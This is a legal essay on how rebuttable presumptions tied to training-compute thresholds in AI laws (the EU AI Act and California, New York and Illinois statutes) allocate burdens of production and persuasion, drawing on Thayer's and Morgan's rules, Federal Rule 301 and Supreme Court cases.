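# Burden of Production and Burden of Persuasion in Legal Presumptions of Dangerous AI Capability

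## What a presumption of dangerous capability is, and the two burdens it can move

A legal presumption is a rule that requires a decision-maker to accept one fact once someone has proved another. Courts have long used presumptions where the fact that matters is hard to prove but a related fact is easy to prove. For example, the sender of a letter can seldom prove that it arrived, but can prove having addressed, stamped and posted it. Common-law courts will then presume that the letter arrived unless the addressee produces evidence that it did not. Lawyers call the posting the *basic fact*, the arrival the *presumed fact*, and the addressee's evidence the *rebuttal*.

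Legislators have begun to handle artificial intelligence in the same way. They worry about what a model can do, for example whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, but they can more readily count the computation used to train it. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single arithmetic step on a computer. Training the largest models takes so many that people write the totals as powers of ten. Under a presumption of dangerous capability, once someone has shown the training compute, everyone must take the capability as given until the developer answers.

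The best-known example is in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The basic fact is that the training of a general-purpose model (one that can serve many tasks) used more than 10^25 FLOP in total (paragraph 2 of the text in force, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page). The presumed fact is that the model has "high impact capabilities", which the Act's preamble defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models (*Recital 111*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

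So the presumed fact is a comparison with the leaders of the field, not a finding that the model can do any particular harmful thing. The step from capability to danger is separate. Under paragraph 1, a model with high-impact capabilities counts as a model "with systemic risk", and its developer (the Act's word is "provider") takes on extra duties. A developer could in principle contest either the presumed capability or the step from capability to danger. Which challenge can succeed depends a good deal on the wording of the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Act's route for rebuttal.

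### Presumption, inference and definition

Two other kinds of rule can start from the same compute figure, and a careless drafter can write either one by mistake instead of a presumption. Under an *optional inference*, the decision-maker may conclude from the compute that the model is highly capable, but doesn't have to. Under a *conclusive rule*, the decision-maker must reach that conclusion regardless of any contrary evidence.

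If the developer files nothing, a regulator who finds the compute figure unconvincing can still decide, under an optional inference, that the model does not have high-impact capabilities. Under a rebuttable presumption, the regulator must treat the model as having them. If the developer instead files an answer good enough to persuade anyone, it defeats a rebuttable presumption but has no effect under a conclusive rule.

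California, New York and Illinois all chose a conclusive threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (broadly, a general-purpose one) trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The duties depend on that definition. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

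The definition applies regardless of what the model can do. A developer might show that it had used 2 × 10^26 FLOP on a botched training run and ended up with a useless model, but that model would still be a frontier model. The developer could dispute only the calculation of how much compute it had used. Strictly speaking, the Californian legislators presumed nothing, because they wrote only that certain duties apply to every such model, not that every such model is dangerous. That distinction makes no practical difference to a developer who wants to escape those duties.

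New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition. Legislators replaced the earlier version of the law in 2026, and the New York State Legislature's *Section 1420* (2026) repeats California's threshold almost word for word. The replacement bill, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, bases duties of disclosure and incident reporting on that threshold. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports the same 10^26 threshold. California's law is already in force, while New York's law and most provisions of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027.

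The European rule has not changed. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (the *Digital Omnibus on AI*). In Chapter V, which holds the rules on general-purpose models, they rewrote only Article 56(6), on how the authorities monitor codes of practice, and left Articles 51 and 52 unchanged. They also kept the Commission's power to adjust the compute threshold by delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission could therefore change the threshold without a new statute, but it was still 10^25 in the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026.

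### Why legislators presume from compute

One reason for a legislature to presume dangerous capability from training compute, rather than make the regulator prove each model's capabilities, is that compute is easy to measure. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, first published in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that training compute is an objective quantity that a developer can estimate before training and an outsider can verify afterwards. Compute also costs so much at the frontier that a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

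However, according to the same article, there is no agreed standard for counting training compute, and most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Under the AI Act, the count is cumulative and includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. A developer that follows the common convention could therefore report a figure below the threshold for a model that exceeds it under the Act. Anyone who drafts a presumption has to define the basic fact as carefully as the presumed fact, or the parties will dispute the basic fact instead.

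Compute also has the advantage of being known early. Training a large model takes planning, and the developer must set aside the hardware in advance, so it can tell before training ends whether the model will cross the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* shows that the European legislators relied on this point. They wanted the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to receive notice before a model came onto the market, especially an open-source model, since compliance may be harder to secure once anyone can download it. Capabilities tend to become known later, and Recital 111 acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better only after its release.

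Testing for capability is slow and expensive by comparison. It takes access to the model, people who know the relevant field, and a large number of tasks, and the testers may still look in the wrong place. The article on compute thresholds describes an apparent jump in capability during the development of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Small versions scored close to zero on arithmetic, and then performance rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers dispute that such jumps are real and attribute them to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. But for many tasks the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, so a regulator waiting for a gradual warning might not get one.

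The developer holds the evidence of capability, including the model itself, the training records and the results of internal tests. California legislators noted in their findings that companies do internal research on the effects of their technology, and that public trust would benefit from access to information about what frontier models can do. If the regulator has to prove capability, it must first get the proof from the developer, which would gain by withholding it. Under a presumption, a developer that produces no evidence loses on that issue.

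I would not put equal weight on these reasons.

Compute is easy to measure and known early, which justifies any compute threshold, including California's. Letting the developer rebut the threshold is justified because compute is an imperfect guide to capability and the developer is best placed to show where it is inaccurate.

The article on compute thresholds cites research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace holds for three years, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP will take a sixteenth of that, about 6 × 10^23, and strong models will fall below a fixed threshold. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, adds that a developer can derive a small model from a large one and keep much of its behaviour at a fraction of the cost. She also expects the opposite error, citing a projection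 from the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those may be far behind the frontier of their day.

Rebuttal corrects only one of these errors, because it can release a weak model above the compute threshold but cannot bring in a strong model below it. European legislators dealt with strong models below the threshold by including any model that proves to have high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute, and by letting the Commission designate a model by decision. Maldonado would rather have Congress commission a definition based on capability and update it regularly. That definition would track the real concern more closely, but someone would still have to prove the capability, which is the difficulty that led legislators to use compute.

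### Two burdens and a standard of proof

Calling a presumption rebuttable doesn't specify what the developer must do to rebut it. People use "the burden of proof" loosely to cover two duties. The *burden of production* is the duty to put forward enough evidence for an issue to be considered. The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the decision-maker, so the party bearing it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The *standard of proof* sets how convinced the decision-maker must be for a party to meet the burden of persuasion. In ordinary civil cases in the United States, the standard is the *preponderance* of the evidence, which means more likely than not.

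Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and nobody disputes the figure. The developer files one report, which shows that the model scored low on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. The regulator has no other evidence. The case would not arise in California, because the model used less than a third of the compute needed to qualify as a frontier model there. A presumption set at 10^25 FLOP would apply, because the model used three times that amount, and the report would be the developer's only rebuttal evidence.

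If the presumption moves only the burden of production, the developer's report needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. Unless it is very thin, the report probably meets that standard, and the regulator must then prove that the model has those capabilities. If the presumption also moves the burden of persuasion, the developer must convince the regulator that the model lacks them. American lawyers call the first position Thayer's rule and the second Morgan's rule.

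The difference matters when the regulator cannot decide. Suppose the low scores are evidence that the model is not dangerous, the large training run is evidence that it is, and the two weigh the same, which lawyers call *equipoise*. The model then stays in the regulated class if the developer bears the burden of persuasion and leaves it if the regulator does, even though the report and the regulator's opinion of it are the same in both cases.

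Changing the standard of proof can change the outcome without moving either burden. If the developer bears the burden of persuasion and the regulator, after reading the report, thinks it 60% likely that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, the developer wins on a preponderance standard. American law also has a stricter standard, "clear and convincing evidence", which requires distinctly more than a bare likelihood, though courts attach no fixed percentage to it. Under that standard, the developer would very probably lose at 60%.

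A drafter who specifies one of these three settings has not specified the others. They are not fully independent, since a party that must convince the regulator will have to produce some evidence. A statute that says only that the developer may "rebut" the presumption leaves all three open, so the single benchmark report could succeed or fail under it.

The drafter of such a rule first has to decide which burden the presumption moves. If an existing rule doesn't say, the person applying it must work out what a court or agency will assume. The drafter then has to decide how strong a rebuttal must be, what kinds of evidence can show that a model lacks a capability, and whether the developer, a regulator or a court judges that evidence. After making these choices, the drafter can test the rule with numerical examples to see whether the presumption binds, gives way to almost any evidence, or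 cannot be rebutted at all.

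## Choosing which burden moves: Thayer's rule and Morgan's rule

American lawyers have argued for more than a century about what should happen to a presumption once the other side offers evidence against it. James Bradley Thayer, a law professor at Harvard, gave one answer in *A Preliminary Treatise on Evidence at the Common Law* (1898). Edmund Morgan, who taught at Harvard a generation later, gave a different one in a series of articles in the 1930s. Much of the later writing defends one of these positions or proposes a compromise.

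The earlier example of the developer with a 3 × 10^25 FLOP model and one report of low benchmark scores shows what each rule does. Assume that the regulator and the developer argue the point before a tribunal independent of both, so that it is clear who has to persuade whom.

### Thayer's rule

Thayer held that a presumption's only effect is to make the opposing party come forward with evidence. Broadfoot, in *Presumptions Under Arizona Law* (1993), quotes him as saying that this "and this alone" is the characteristic work of a presumption.

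The party that relies on the presumption must first prove the basic fact. If the opponent then offers nothing, the judge directs a verdict on the point, treating the presumed fact as established without leaving it to the jury. If the opponent offers evidence from which a reasonable person could find the presumed fact untrue, the presumption disappears. The jury hears nothing about it and weighs the evidence as in any other case. The party that relied on the presumption still has to persuade the jury, so it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

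Lawyers call Thayer's rule the "bursting bubble" theory. *Michigan Rule of Evidence 301, I Presume* (Benson, 2008) repeats a Missouri court's 1906 comparison of presumptions to bats that come out at twilight and vanish in the sunshine of actual facts.

Broadfoot illustrates the rule with a man whom the law presumes dead because he has been missing for seven years without a word. If the opponent produces evidence that the man said before leaving that he would stay away for ten years, the presumption no longer applies. The jury can still conclude that he is dead, because seven years of silence is some evidence of death, but it doesn't have to.

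Likewise, the developer's benchmark report bursts the presumption if a reasonable person who believed it could conclude that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The regulator may still cite the training compute as evidence, but it loses if the tribunal finds the compute and the low scores equally convincing.

The report only has to be good enough *if believed*. American employment law shows how much difference this can make, and Justice Neil Gorsuch used it to illustrate his defense of the production-only view in a 2021 dissent (FindLaw, 2021). An employee who sues for discrimination can raise a presumption by proving a few simple facts, for instance that she was qualified for a job and that the employer rejected her and kept looking. In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the lower court had required the employer to prove that it had a legitimate reason for its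 decision. The Supreme Court held that the employer only had to produce evidence of one, and that the burden of proving discrimination stayed with the employee throughout.

*St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993) was a harder case because the trial judge did not believe the reasons the employer gave. The judge still ruled for the employer because the employee had not shown that race was the real motive. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that disbelief in the employer's reasons did not entitle the employee to win. The employer had ended the presumption by offering evidence of those reasons, even though the judge later rejected them. A judge in that position may infer discrimination from the false explanation together with the rest of the proof, but does not have to.

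A developer facing a Thayer presumption would be in that employer's position. Suppose the tribunal finds the developer's benchmark report worthless, perhaps because the testers ran the model without the tools that customers will give it. The regulator still has to persuade the tribunal that the model is highly capable, using whatever it can infer from the compute figure and the developer's behaviour.

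### Morgan's rule

Under Morgan's rule, the opponent has to persuade the jury that the presumed fact is untrue. As under Thayer's rule, the opponent loses if it offers no evidence or too little to support a finding. If a reasonable person could find either way, the jury decides whether the opponent has shown that the presumed fact is more likely false than true, so the opponent loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

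According to Broadfoot, Morgan originally suggested in *Some Observations Concerning Presumptions* (1931) that judges should work out why each presumption existed and give it an effect to match. By the time he wrote *Presumptions* (1937), he had decided that judges could not do this quickly enough during a trial, so he proposed one rule for every presumption. In *TePoel v. Larson* (1952), the Minnesota Supreme Court repeated his formula from one of its earlier decisions: the sole effect of a presumption should be to make the opponent persuade the jury that the presumed fact does not exist. Morgan accepted that critics could call this rule just as arbitrary as Thayer's, but he thought it would at least be simpler to apply, since the judge would not have to mention the presumption to the jury.

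The table compares the results for the 3 × 10^25 model under the two rules, on a preponderance standard.

| State of the evidence | Thayer's rule | Morgan's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The developer files nothing | Regulated | Regulated |
| The report is too thin to support a finding | Regulated | Regulated |
| The report is adequate, but the tribunal thinks the model probably has high-impact capabilities | Regulated | Regulated |
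| The report is adequate, and the evidence is in equipoise | Not regulated | Regulated |
| The report is adequate if believed, the tribunal does not believe it, and the compute figure alone could not support a finding | Not regulated | Regulated |
| The report is adequate, and the tribunal thinks the model probably lacks high-impact capabilities | Not regulated | Not regulated |

The rules differ only in the fourth and fifth of the six rows, and the fifth is a special case of the fourth. If the tribunal gives no weight to either the report or the compute figure, neither side has any evidence, which is also a tie. How much the dispute between Thayer and Morgan matters depends on how often tribunals will end up in those two rows.

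### The case for Thayer's rule

A presumption fills a gap in the evidence. If nobody can say whether a letter arrived, a court has to assume something. Once the addressee testifies that it never came, the court has testimony to weigh and no longer needs the assumption. On this view, a presumption is a procedural aid and should not influence the result after both sides have presented evidence.

This argument is stronger in AI regulation than in most lawsuits. In an American civil case, each side can usually make the other hand over its documents before trial, so a rule that only makes the opponent produce evidence adds fairly little. A regulator may have no such power over a developer. If the developer has the test results and the regulator has only a compute figure, a rule that makes the developer produce evidence may get the regulator most of what it wanted.

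The choice between the rules also depends on who should bear the risk of a mistake. Benson writes that a plaintiff disturbs the natural order by suing, and that the law therefore generally makes the plaintiff prove the facts. He reports that the Michigan Supreme Court has held that the party alleging a fact should suffer the consequences of failing to prove it. A regulator that wants to put duties on a developer is much like a plaintiff. Under Morgan's rule, it could impose them even if, after a full hearing, nobody can say whether the developer's model is dangerous.

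That argument depends on what counts as the natural order. If the legislature has decided that everyone who trains above 10^25 FLOP must comply, the developer asking to be let out is the one seeking a change. So the argument supports Thayer's rule only for someone who already thinks models should be free of these duties until the regulator shows otherwise.

Thayer's defenders have a better reply to the charge that their rule leaves a presumption with almost no effect. The evidence behind a presumption remains after the presumption disappears. The committee comment in the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 301. Presumptions in General in Civil Actions and Proceedings*, written in 1977 for a rule that follows Thayer, states that the basic fact keeps whatever weight it has as evidence. If it is strong enough, the judge may tell the jury that it can infer the presumed fact. A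 regulator facing the benchmark report could therefore still argue that developers who use 3 × 10^25 FLOP do not usually get a mediocre model.

The strength of that argument depends on the date, because the AI Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, and those keep improving. When only a handful of developers had trained models above 10^25 FLOP, crossing that threshold was good evidence that a model was near the frontier. It is weaker evidence once many have crossed it and the leaders are far above it. Under Thayer's rule, a presumption with a fixed threshold therefore weakens every year, because the inference that survives the rebuttal weakens.

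Some people will see this as a point in Thayer's favour, since a presumption probably should weaken as the facts behind it change. Under Morgan's rule, the developer of an unremarkable model would still have to prove that it was unremarkable. But that proof should also get easier as the leading models pull further ahead, so the developer's cost is mostly that of the hearing.

Most American courts followed Thayer's rule. The Minnesota court wrote in *TePoel v. Larson* that the great weight of authority in the country supported it. *In Support of the Thayer Theory of Presumptions*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, found little to criticise in the courts' results but hopeless confusion in their reasoning.

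### The case for Morgan's rule

Morgan thought that Thayer had made a complicated problem simple by ignoring the complications. Legislatures and courts create presumptions for particular reasons, and Morgan could not see why those reasons should stop counting as soon as the opponent produced some evidence. Broadfoot lists the four that he gave:

- *Procedural convenience.* When two people die in the same accident and nobody can tell who died first, presuming that they died together lets the court get on with the case.
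- *Access to evidence.* When a parcel passes through several carriers and arrives broken, the law presumes that the last carrier broke it, because the carriers could watch the parcel and the customer could not.
- *Probability.* Properly posted letters nearly always arrive.
- *Social policy.* The law presumes that a child born during a marriage is a child of that marriage, partly because this is likely and partly because it protects the child.

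All four can lend some support to a presumption of dangerous capability. Social policy can do so because a legislature may prefer to be cautious about models that could help someone build a weapon.

Morgan's favourite examples were cases like *McIver v. Schwartz*, from Rhode Island. A car damaged the plaintiff's property. The defendant admitted that he owned the car and that his employee was driving it. The law presumed from those facts that the employee was driving on the defendant's business, which would make the defendant liable. The defendant, the only witness on the point, testified that the employee was not, but neither the judge nor the jury believed him. The plaintiff had no further evidence. The trial judge nonetheless let the jury find for the plaintiff. The defendant objected that, under Thayer's rule, the plaintiff should have lost as soon as the defendant testified, whether or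 not anyone believed him.

It is hard to like a rule under which that defendant wins, because an opponent with no honest answer can escape the presumption by lying, as long as the lie would be sufficient if true.

Still, the example is a little unfair to Thayer. The defendant's objection works only if, without the presumption, ownership of the car and employment of the driver could not support a finding that the employee was at work. If they could, the jury was free to disbelieve the defendant and make that finding. Morgan also assumed that *any* contrary evidence ends the presumption, credible or not, whereas the Minnesota committee requires evidence that would justify a finding. Under a careful version of Thayer's rule, the presumption is therefore harder to remove than Morgan suggested, though testimony that nobody believes can still remove it.

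His argument from access to evidence is harder to answer, and it matters most for AI. The developer chooses which tests to run and which results to file. Under Thayer's rule, one adequate report is enough to rebut the presumption, so a developer with good lawyers will file that report and nothing more. The regulator must then carry the burden of persuasion with only a compute figure and a selective report. It still can't see most of the evidence, and that lack of access was the reason for the presumption.

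Under Morgan's rule the developer has a reason to keep producing evidence. If its report leaves out the tests a sceptical reader would most want to see, the tribunal may not be persuaded, and the developer then loses on that issue. Neither rule forces a developer to disclose a result that hurts it. A legislature that wants those results has to give the regulator a separate power to demand them, and once the regulator uses that power, the access argument for Morgan's rule is much weaker.

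### How Congress changed Federal Rule 301

Congress had to choose between the two rules when it enacted the Federal Rules of Evidence, which apply to trials in federal courts. The committee notes published with the *Rules of Evidence* in the United States Code record four steps in that choice.

The Advisory Committee that drafted the rules chose Morgan's rule. Under its version of Rule 301, once a party had proved the basic facts, the opponent had to prove that the presumed fact did not exist. The committee cited Morgan's 1933 article on jury instructions and his 1937 article with John Maguire. It took from the 1937 article the criticism that the bursting bubble theory gives presumptions too "slight and evanescent" an effect. The Supreme Court sent this version to Congress.

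The committee also had to satisfy itself that the Constitution allows a presumption to shift the burden of persuasion, a question that matters to anyone drafting an American AI statute. It found two Supreme Court decisions about railways confusing on this point. In 1910 the Court upheld a Mississippi statute that presumed negligence when a train caused an injury, noting that the railway only had to produce some evidence in reply. In 1929 it struck down a Georgia statute that made the railway prove it had taken reasonable care, partly because it saw no rational connection between a collision at a crossing and negligence by anyone in particular. The committee considered the question settled, at least for civil cases, by *Dick v. New York Life Insurance Co.* (1959), in which the Court applied without hesitation a North Dakota rule that made an insurer prove that a man's death by gunshot was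 suicide.

The committee noted that in criminal cases the Court still requires a rational connection between the basic fact and the presumed fact, so a drafter who attaches criminal penalties to a presumption has less freedom in designing it.

In *Ferry v. Ramsey* (1928), a civil case discussed in the notes, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if a state could have made bank directors personally liable in every case, it could also take the milder step of making them liable subject to a presumption. By the same logic, a legislature that may regulate every model above a compute threshold outright, as California's did, may instead regulate those models but exempt any developer that proves its model is weak. The Supreme Court has declined to extend this reasoning to criminal law.

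The House of Representatives tried to find a compromise. Its Judiciary Committee agreed that the bursting bubble gave presumptions too little effect. But it thought Morgan's rule, which it described as the view of only a few courts, went too far by moving the burden of persuasion permanently, however much contrary evidence came in. Under the House version, a presumption would survive contrary evidence but leave the burden of persuasion where it was. It would count as sufficient evidence of the presumed fact, for the jury to weigh with all the other evidence.

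The Senate committee called the House's provision ill-advised. It argued that a presumption tells a court how to deal with evidence but isn't itself evidence, so a jury told to weigh one against a witness's testimony would have nothing to weigh. California had tried much the same rule and repealed it after what the senators called "93 troublesome years". The committee deleted the provision and left a presumption that moves only the burden of production. A conference of the two chambers accepted the Senate's text, and it became law in January 1975. Drafters reworded the rule in 2011 without meaning to change its effect.

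Benson reports that most commentators read the result as Thayer's rule. But under the conference report, if the opponent offers no contrary evidence, the judge is to tell the jury that it *may* presume the fact. Thayer would have said that it must, and under the Minnesota rule the judge directs a verdict. Read literally, the report would let a jury reject a presumed fact that nobody had contradicted. Anyone adapting this language for an AI statute should write "must".

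The House's idea would also cause trouble in an AI case. A tribunal would have to weigh the benchmark report against both the compute figure and the presumption based on it. If the tribunal gave weight to both, it would count the same fact twice.

### Goldman Sachs and the even balance

The Supreme Court returned to the choice in *Goldman Sachs Group v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021). Several pension funds had sued Goldman Sachs for securities fraud. They alleged that it had kept its share price artificially high with general assurances, such as the claim that its clients' interests always came first, while it had undisclosed conflicts of interest.

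Shareholders who sue for fraud normally have to prove that they relied on the false statement. Since *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), courts have presumed reliance if the market price reflected the statement. Goldman could defeat that presumption with evidence that its statements had not affected the price. The parties disagreed about whether Goldman had to *prove* this or only produce evidence of it, and Goldman relied on Rule 301.

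Goldman lost on this point by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that Rule 301 does not stop courts from reassigning the burden of persuasion under a federal statute, and that the Court's earlier decisions on this presumption had already done so. Those decisions required a defendant to show that the statement did not affect the price, which a defendant could rarely do just by producing some relevant evidence. Justia's summary of *Goldman Sachs Group, Inc. v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021) includes a more practical reason. If any competent evidence were enough, defendants could shift the burden back to shareholders in almost every case, for example by pointing out how vague their own statements were.

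Barrett then played down the importance of the ruling. In most such cases both sides file expert evidence, and the judge decides which is more likely to be right. The burden of persuasion matters only when the evidence is evenly balanced, which in her view should rarely happen.

Gorsuch, writing for the three dissenters, found it odd that the majority would move the burden of persuasion and then say it would rarely matter. He argued that presumptions ordinarily move only the burden of production, which the majority accepted as the general rule. He added that the burden of persuasion is assigned to decide close cases, and that how the law decides them matters even if they are uncommon.

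He is right about that, but the majority also made two claims that seem to contradict each other. It said that who bears the burden of persuasion will hardly ever matter, and that giving Goldman only a burden of production would undo the presumption almost every time. Both can be true only because they describe different cases. If the shareholders have already paid for their own experts, the burden matters only in a tie. But if they have relied on the presumption and prepared nothing else, losing it means having to prove price impact from the beginning, and the burden may decide the whole case.

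An AI regulator could easily be in the second position. Nearly every developer has some benchmark on which its model did badly, just as nearly every company accused of fraud can call its statements vague. If the regulator has not tested the model, the tribunal will have only the developer's selective report and a compute figure, and it may well find neither convincing. How often ties occur will therefore depend on how good the capability tests are and who can run them. Barrett's remark was about litigation between well-funded experts, so it doesn't settle the matter for a regulator with a small staff.

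If the evidence is exactly balanced, the tribunal is equally likely to be wrong whichever way it decides, so it should risk the less harmful mistake. Let *H* be the loss from regulating a model that turns out to be harmless, and *D* the loss from releasing one that turns out to be dangerous. The expected loss is half of *H* from regulating and half of *D* from releasing, so the tribunal should decide against the developer whenever *D* is larger than *H*.

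If the duties consist of testing and paperwork and the danger is a weapon or a crippled computer network, *D* is surely larger than *H*. That is less clear if the duties could keep a useful model off the market for a year. A drafter who thinks *D* is *much* larger than *H* should do more than keep a model in the class when the evidence is evenly balanced, because the same reasoning supports keeping it there even when it is probably harmless. To do that, the drafter would have to raise the standard of proof as well as move the burden of persuasion.

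### Rules in between

Some jurisdictions have sought a rule stronger than Thayer's that still does not shift the burden of persuasion. The Indiana Courts' *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* (2014) follows the federal wording closely but adds a sentence giving a presumption "continuing effect even though contrary evidence is received".

The sentence does not specify what the effect is. It could mean that the jury should give the presumption some weight of its own, which would bring back the problem that the Senate committee saw in the House's version. A more sensible reading is that the basic fact remains enough to get the case to the jury, even if it would have been too weak without the presumption. That would help the plaintiff in *McIver v. Schwartz*, whose opponent nobody believed. In the AI example, it would let the tribunal reject a bad report and find that the model has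 high-impact capabilities based on the compute figure, even years from now, when that figure has become poor evidence. The regulator would still lose if the evidence were evenly balanced. This is a reasonable compromise for a legislature worried mainly about flimsy reports, though the legislature would do better to state the effect than to copy Indiana's phrase.

Morgan's earlier idea of sorting presumptions by purpose also deserves another look. Benson thinks any single rule is unworkable because presumptions exist for such different reasons, and he advises lawyers to treat each one as "a rule unto itself". Morgan gave up on sorting because a judge would have to do it in the middle of a trial, for whatever presumption came up, but the drafter of an AI statute has several months to consider the purpose of one presumption.

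The choice of rule for a compute threshold might depend on the legislature's main reason for adopting it. If the reason is that compute predicts capability, Thayer's rule is adequate, since good contrary evidence defeats the prediction and the inference remains when that evidence is bad. If the reason is that the developer holds the evidence, a regulator that can order its own tests needs only the burden of production to move, while one that has to rely on what the developer sends should have the burden of persuasion moved as well. If the legislature would rather over-regulate than under-regulate, only Morgan's rule serves that aim, because under Thayer's rule a model escapes regulation when nobody knows whether it has the dangerous capability.

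### Assigning the burdens directly

Some scholars blamed most of the trouble on the word "presumption". Edward Cleary, the Advisory Committee's reporter, subtitled his 1959 article *Presuming and Pleading* "An Essay on Juristic Immaturity". The committee cited it for the view that presumptions rest on the same considerations of fairness, policy and probability that already decide which facts a plaintiff must prove and which a defendant must prove as a defence. If so, a legislature can directly assign the burden of proving a fact. Ronald Allen, another evidence scholar, argued for abandoning the label in *Presumptions in Civil Actions Reconsidered* (1981). In his view, it covers a mixed set of decisions about how parties prove facts, and courts would do better to make each decision openly.

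The committee's discussion of the Georgia railway case shows the advantage. It wrote that no question of logic would have arisen if the statute had provided that an injury by a train made out a case against the railway and that lack of negligence was a defence for the railway to prove. The railway would have carried the same burden, but the statute would have contained no presumption for anyone to attack as illogical.

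The Minnesota committee made a similar observation about the presumption that a child born during a marriage is legitimate. It considered this a rule of substantive law that assigns the burden of persuasion, not a true presumption.

Some drafters will want to keep the word "presumed." The phrase "presumed to have high-impact capabilities" makes clear to the public why the duties apply and to the developer that it can rebut the presumption. The phrase is a problem when the text doesn't also assign the burdens. A drafter can keep it in a heading and assign the burdens in the operative clause.

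For a production-only rule in Thayer's style, that clause might read:

> This chapter applies to any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. If the developer files evidence from which a reasonable person could find that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, the chapter applies only if the regulator proves that the model has them.

For a rule in Morgan's style, it can be shorter:

> This chapter applies to any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, unless the developer proves that the model more likely than not lacks high-impact capabilities.

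Neither clause contains the word "presume", and a tribunal could apply either without knowing about Thayer or Morgan. Under the first, once the developer of the 3 × 10^25 model files its benchmark report, the regulator needs better evidence than a compute figure. A legislature should choose that clause only if it also gives the regulator access to the model and the staff to test it; otherwise, it should choose the second.

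## Finding out which burden moves when the law does not say

Either of those clauses specifies which burden moves. Many legislatures instead write only "rebuttable presumption," and a developer's lawyer has to work out whether one adequate report is enough to rebut it. The answer depends mostly on who decides the dispute. In an American federal court, the phrase normally moves only the burden of production. In a German civil court, it normally moves the burden of persuasion, and the standard of proof is higher than an American lawyer would expect.

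Someone facing such a statute can usually get an answer by working through these steps in order:

1. Look for words in the statute that assign a burden or classify the presumption. If they exist, they nearly always settle the matter.
2. Identify who will decide: a federal court, a federal agency, a state court or a court abroad. Each has its own default.
3. Before a federal agency, identify who is asking for the order, because that party normally has to persuade.
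4. If the default depends on the purpose of the presumption, as it does in California, find out what purpose the legislature gave.
5. If an agency created the presumption without a statute behind it, check that it is valid at all.

### Federal courts

Under the current text of *Fed. R. Evid. 301* (Counsel Stack), a presumption moves only the burden of production unless a federal statute or the rules provide otherwise. So if Congress wrote only that models above 10^25 FLOP are "rebuttably presumed" dangerous, and a developer filed an adequate report, the regulator would have to persuade the court that the model was dangerous. Rule 301 doesn't define "adequate", but according to vLex's textbook chapter *§ 5.05 Federal Rule 301*, courts use the same test as under Thayer's rule.

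The exception for federal statutes is wider than it looks. Congress can adopt Morgan's rule for a particular presumption, and the Supreme Court sometimes reads a statute as doing so even though no section mentions it. It did so for shareholders in the Goldman Sachs case. *Presumptions and Burden of Proof* (Méndez, 2003) gives an older example, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Court created a Morgan presumption for certain claims of employment discrimination. A regulator with an unclear statute could argue that its presumption would be useless if it shifted only the burden of production. But the Goldman majority could cite the Court's earlier decisions on the same presumption, and there would be no such decisions for a new AI statute.

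Federal courts also hear claims under state law. For example, someone injured by an AI system might sue its developer in a Los Angeles federal court for negligence under California law. Under Rule 302, California law would then govern the effect of any presumption about that claim (Counsel Stack, *Fed. R. Evid. 302*).

### Federal agencies and *Greenwich Collieries*

Rule 301 does not apply when an agency enforces its own rules. The main source in those cases is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which gives "the proponent of a rule or order" the "burden of proof" unless a statute provides otherwise. It was unclear which burden that meant for almost fifty years, until the U.S. Supreme Court settled the question in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994).

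Under its "true doubt" rule, the Department of Labor decided claims for workers' benefits in the worker's favor when the evidence was evenly balanced. Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner for 31 years, claimed benefits, and the judge found the evidence equally strong on both sides on whether he had black lung disease and whether it had disabled him, so she awarded him benefits. His employer objected that the Act required Ondecko to persuade the judge. The Department replied that "burden of proof" in the Act meant only the burden of production, which left the Department free to decide who won when the evidence was evenly balanced.

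Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for six justices, held that "burden of proof" meant the burden of persuasion. Lawyers had once used the phrase for both burdens, but in her view they had largely settled on persuasion by 1946. Congress had listed the two burdens separately in a 1934 statute. The Court had also held in 1981 that the proponent of an order must prove its case by a preponderance, and a standard of proof makes sense only for a burden of persuasion. Ondecko therefore had to lose because the evidence was evenly balanced.

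Justice David Souter dissented, joined by two others. He showed that treatises of the 1940s still complained about the double meaning of "burden of proof". He also showed that the committee reports on the Act described a burden of "coming forward" with evidence, which could rest on both sides at once, unlike the burden of persuasion on a single point. His historical argument is at least as good as O'Connor's, but courts must follow her reading because she wrote for the majority.

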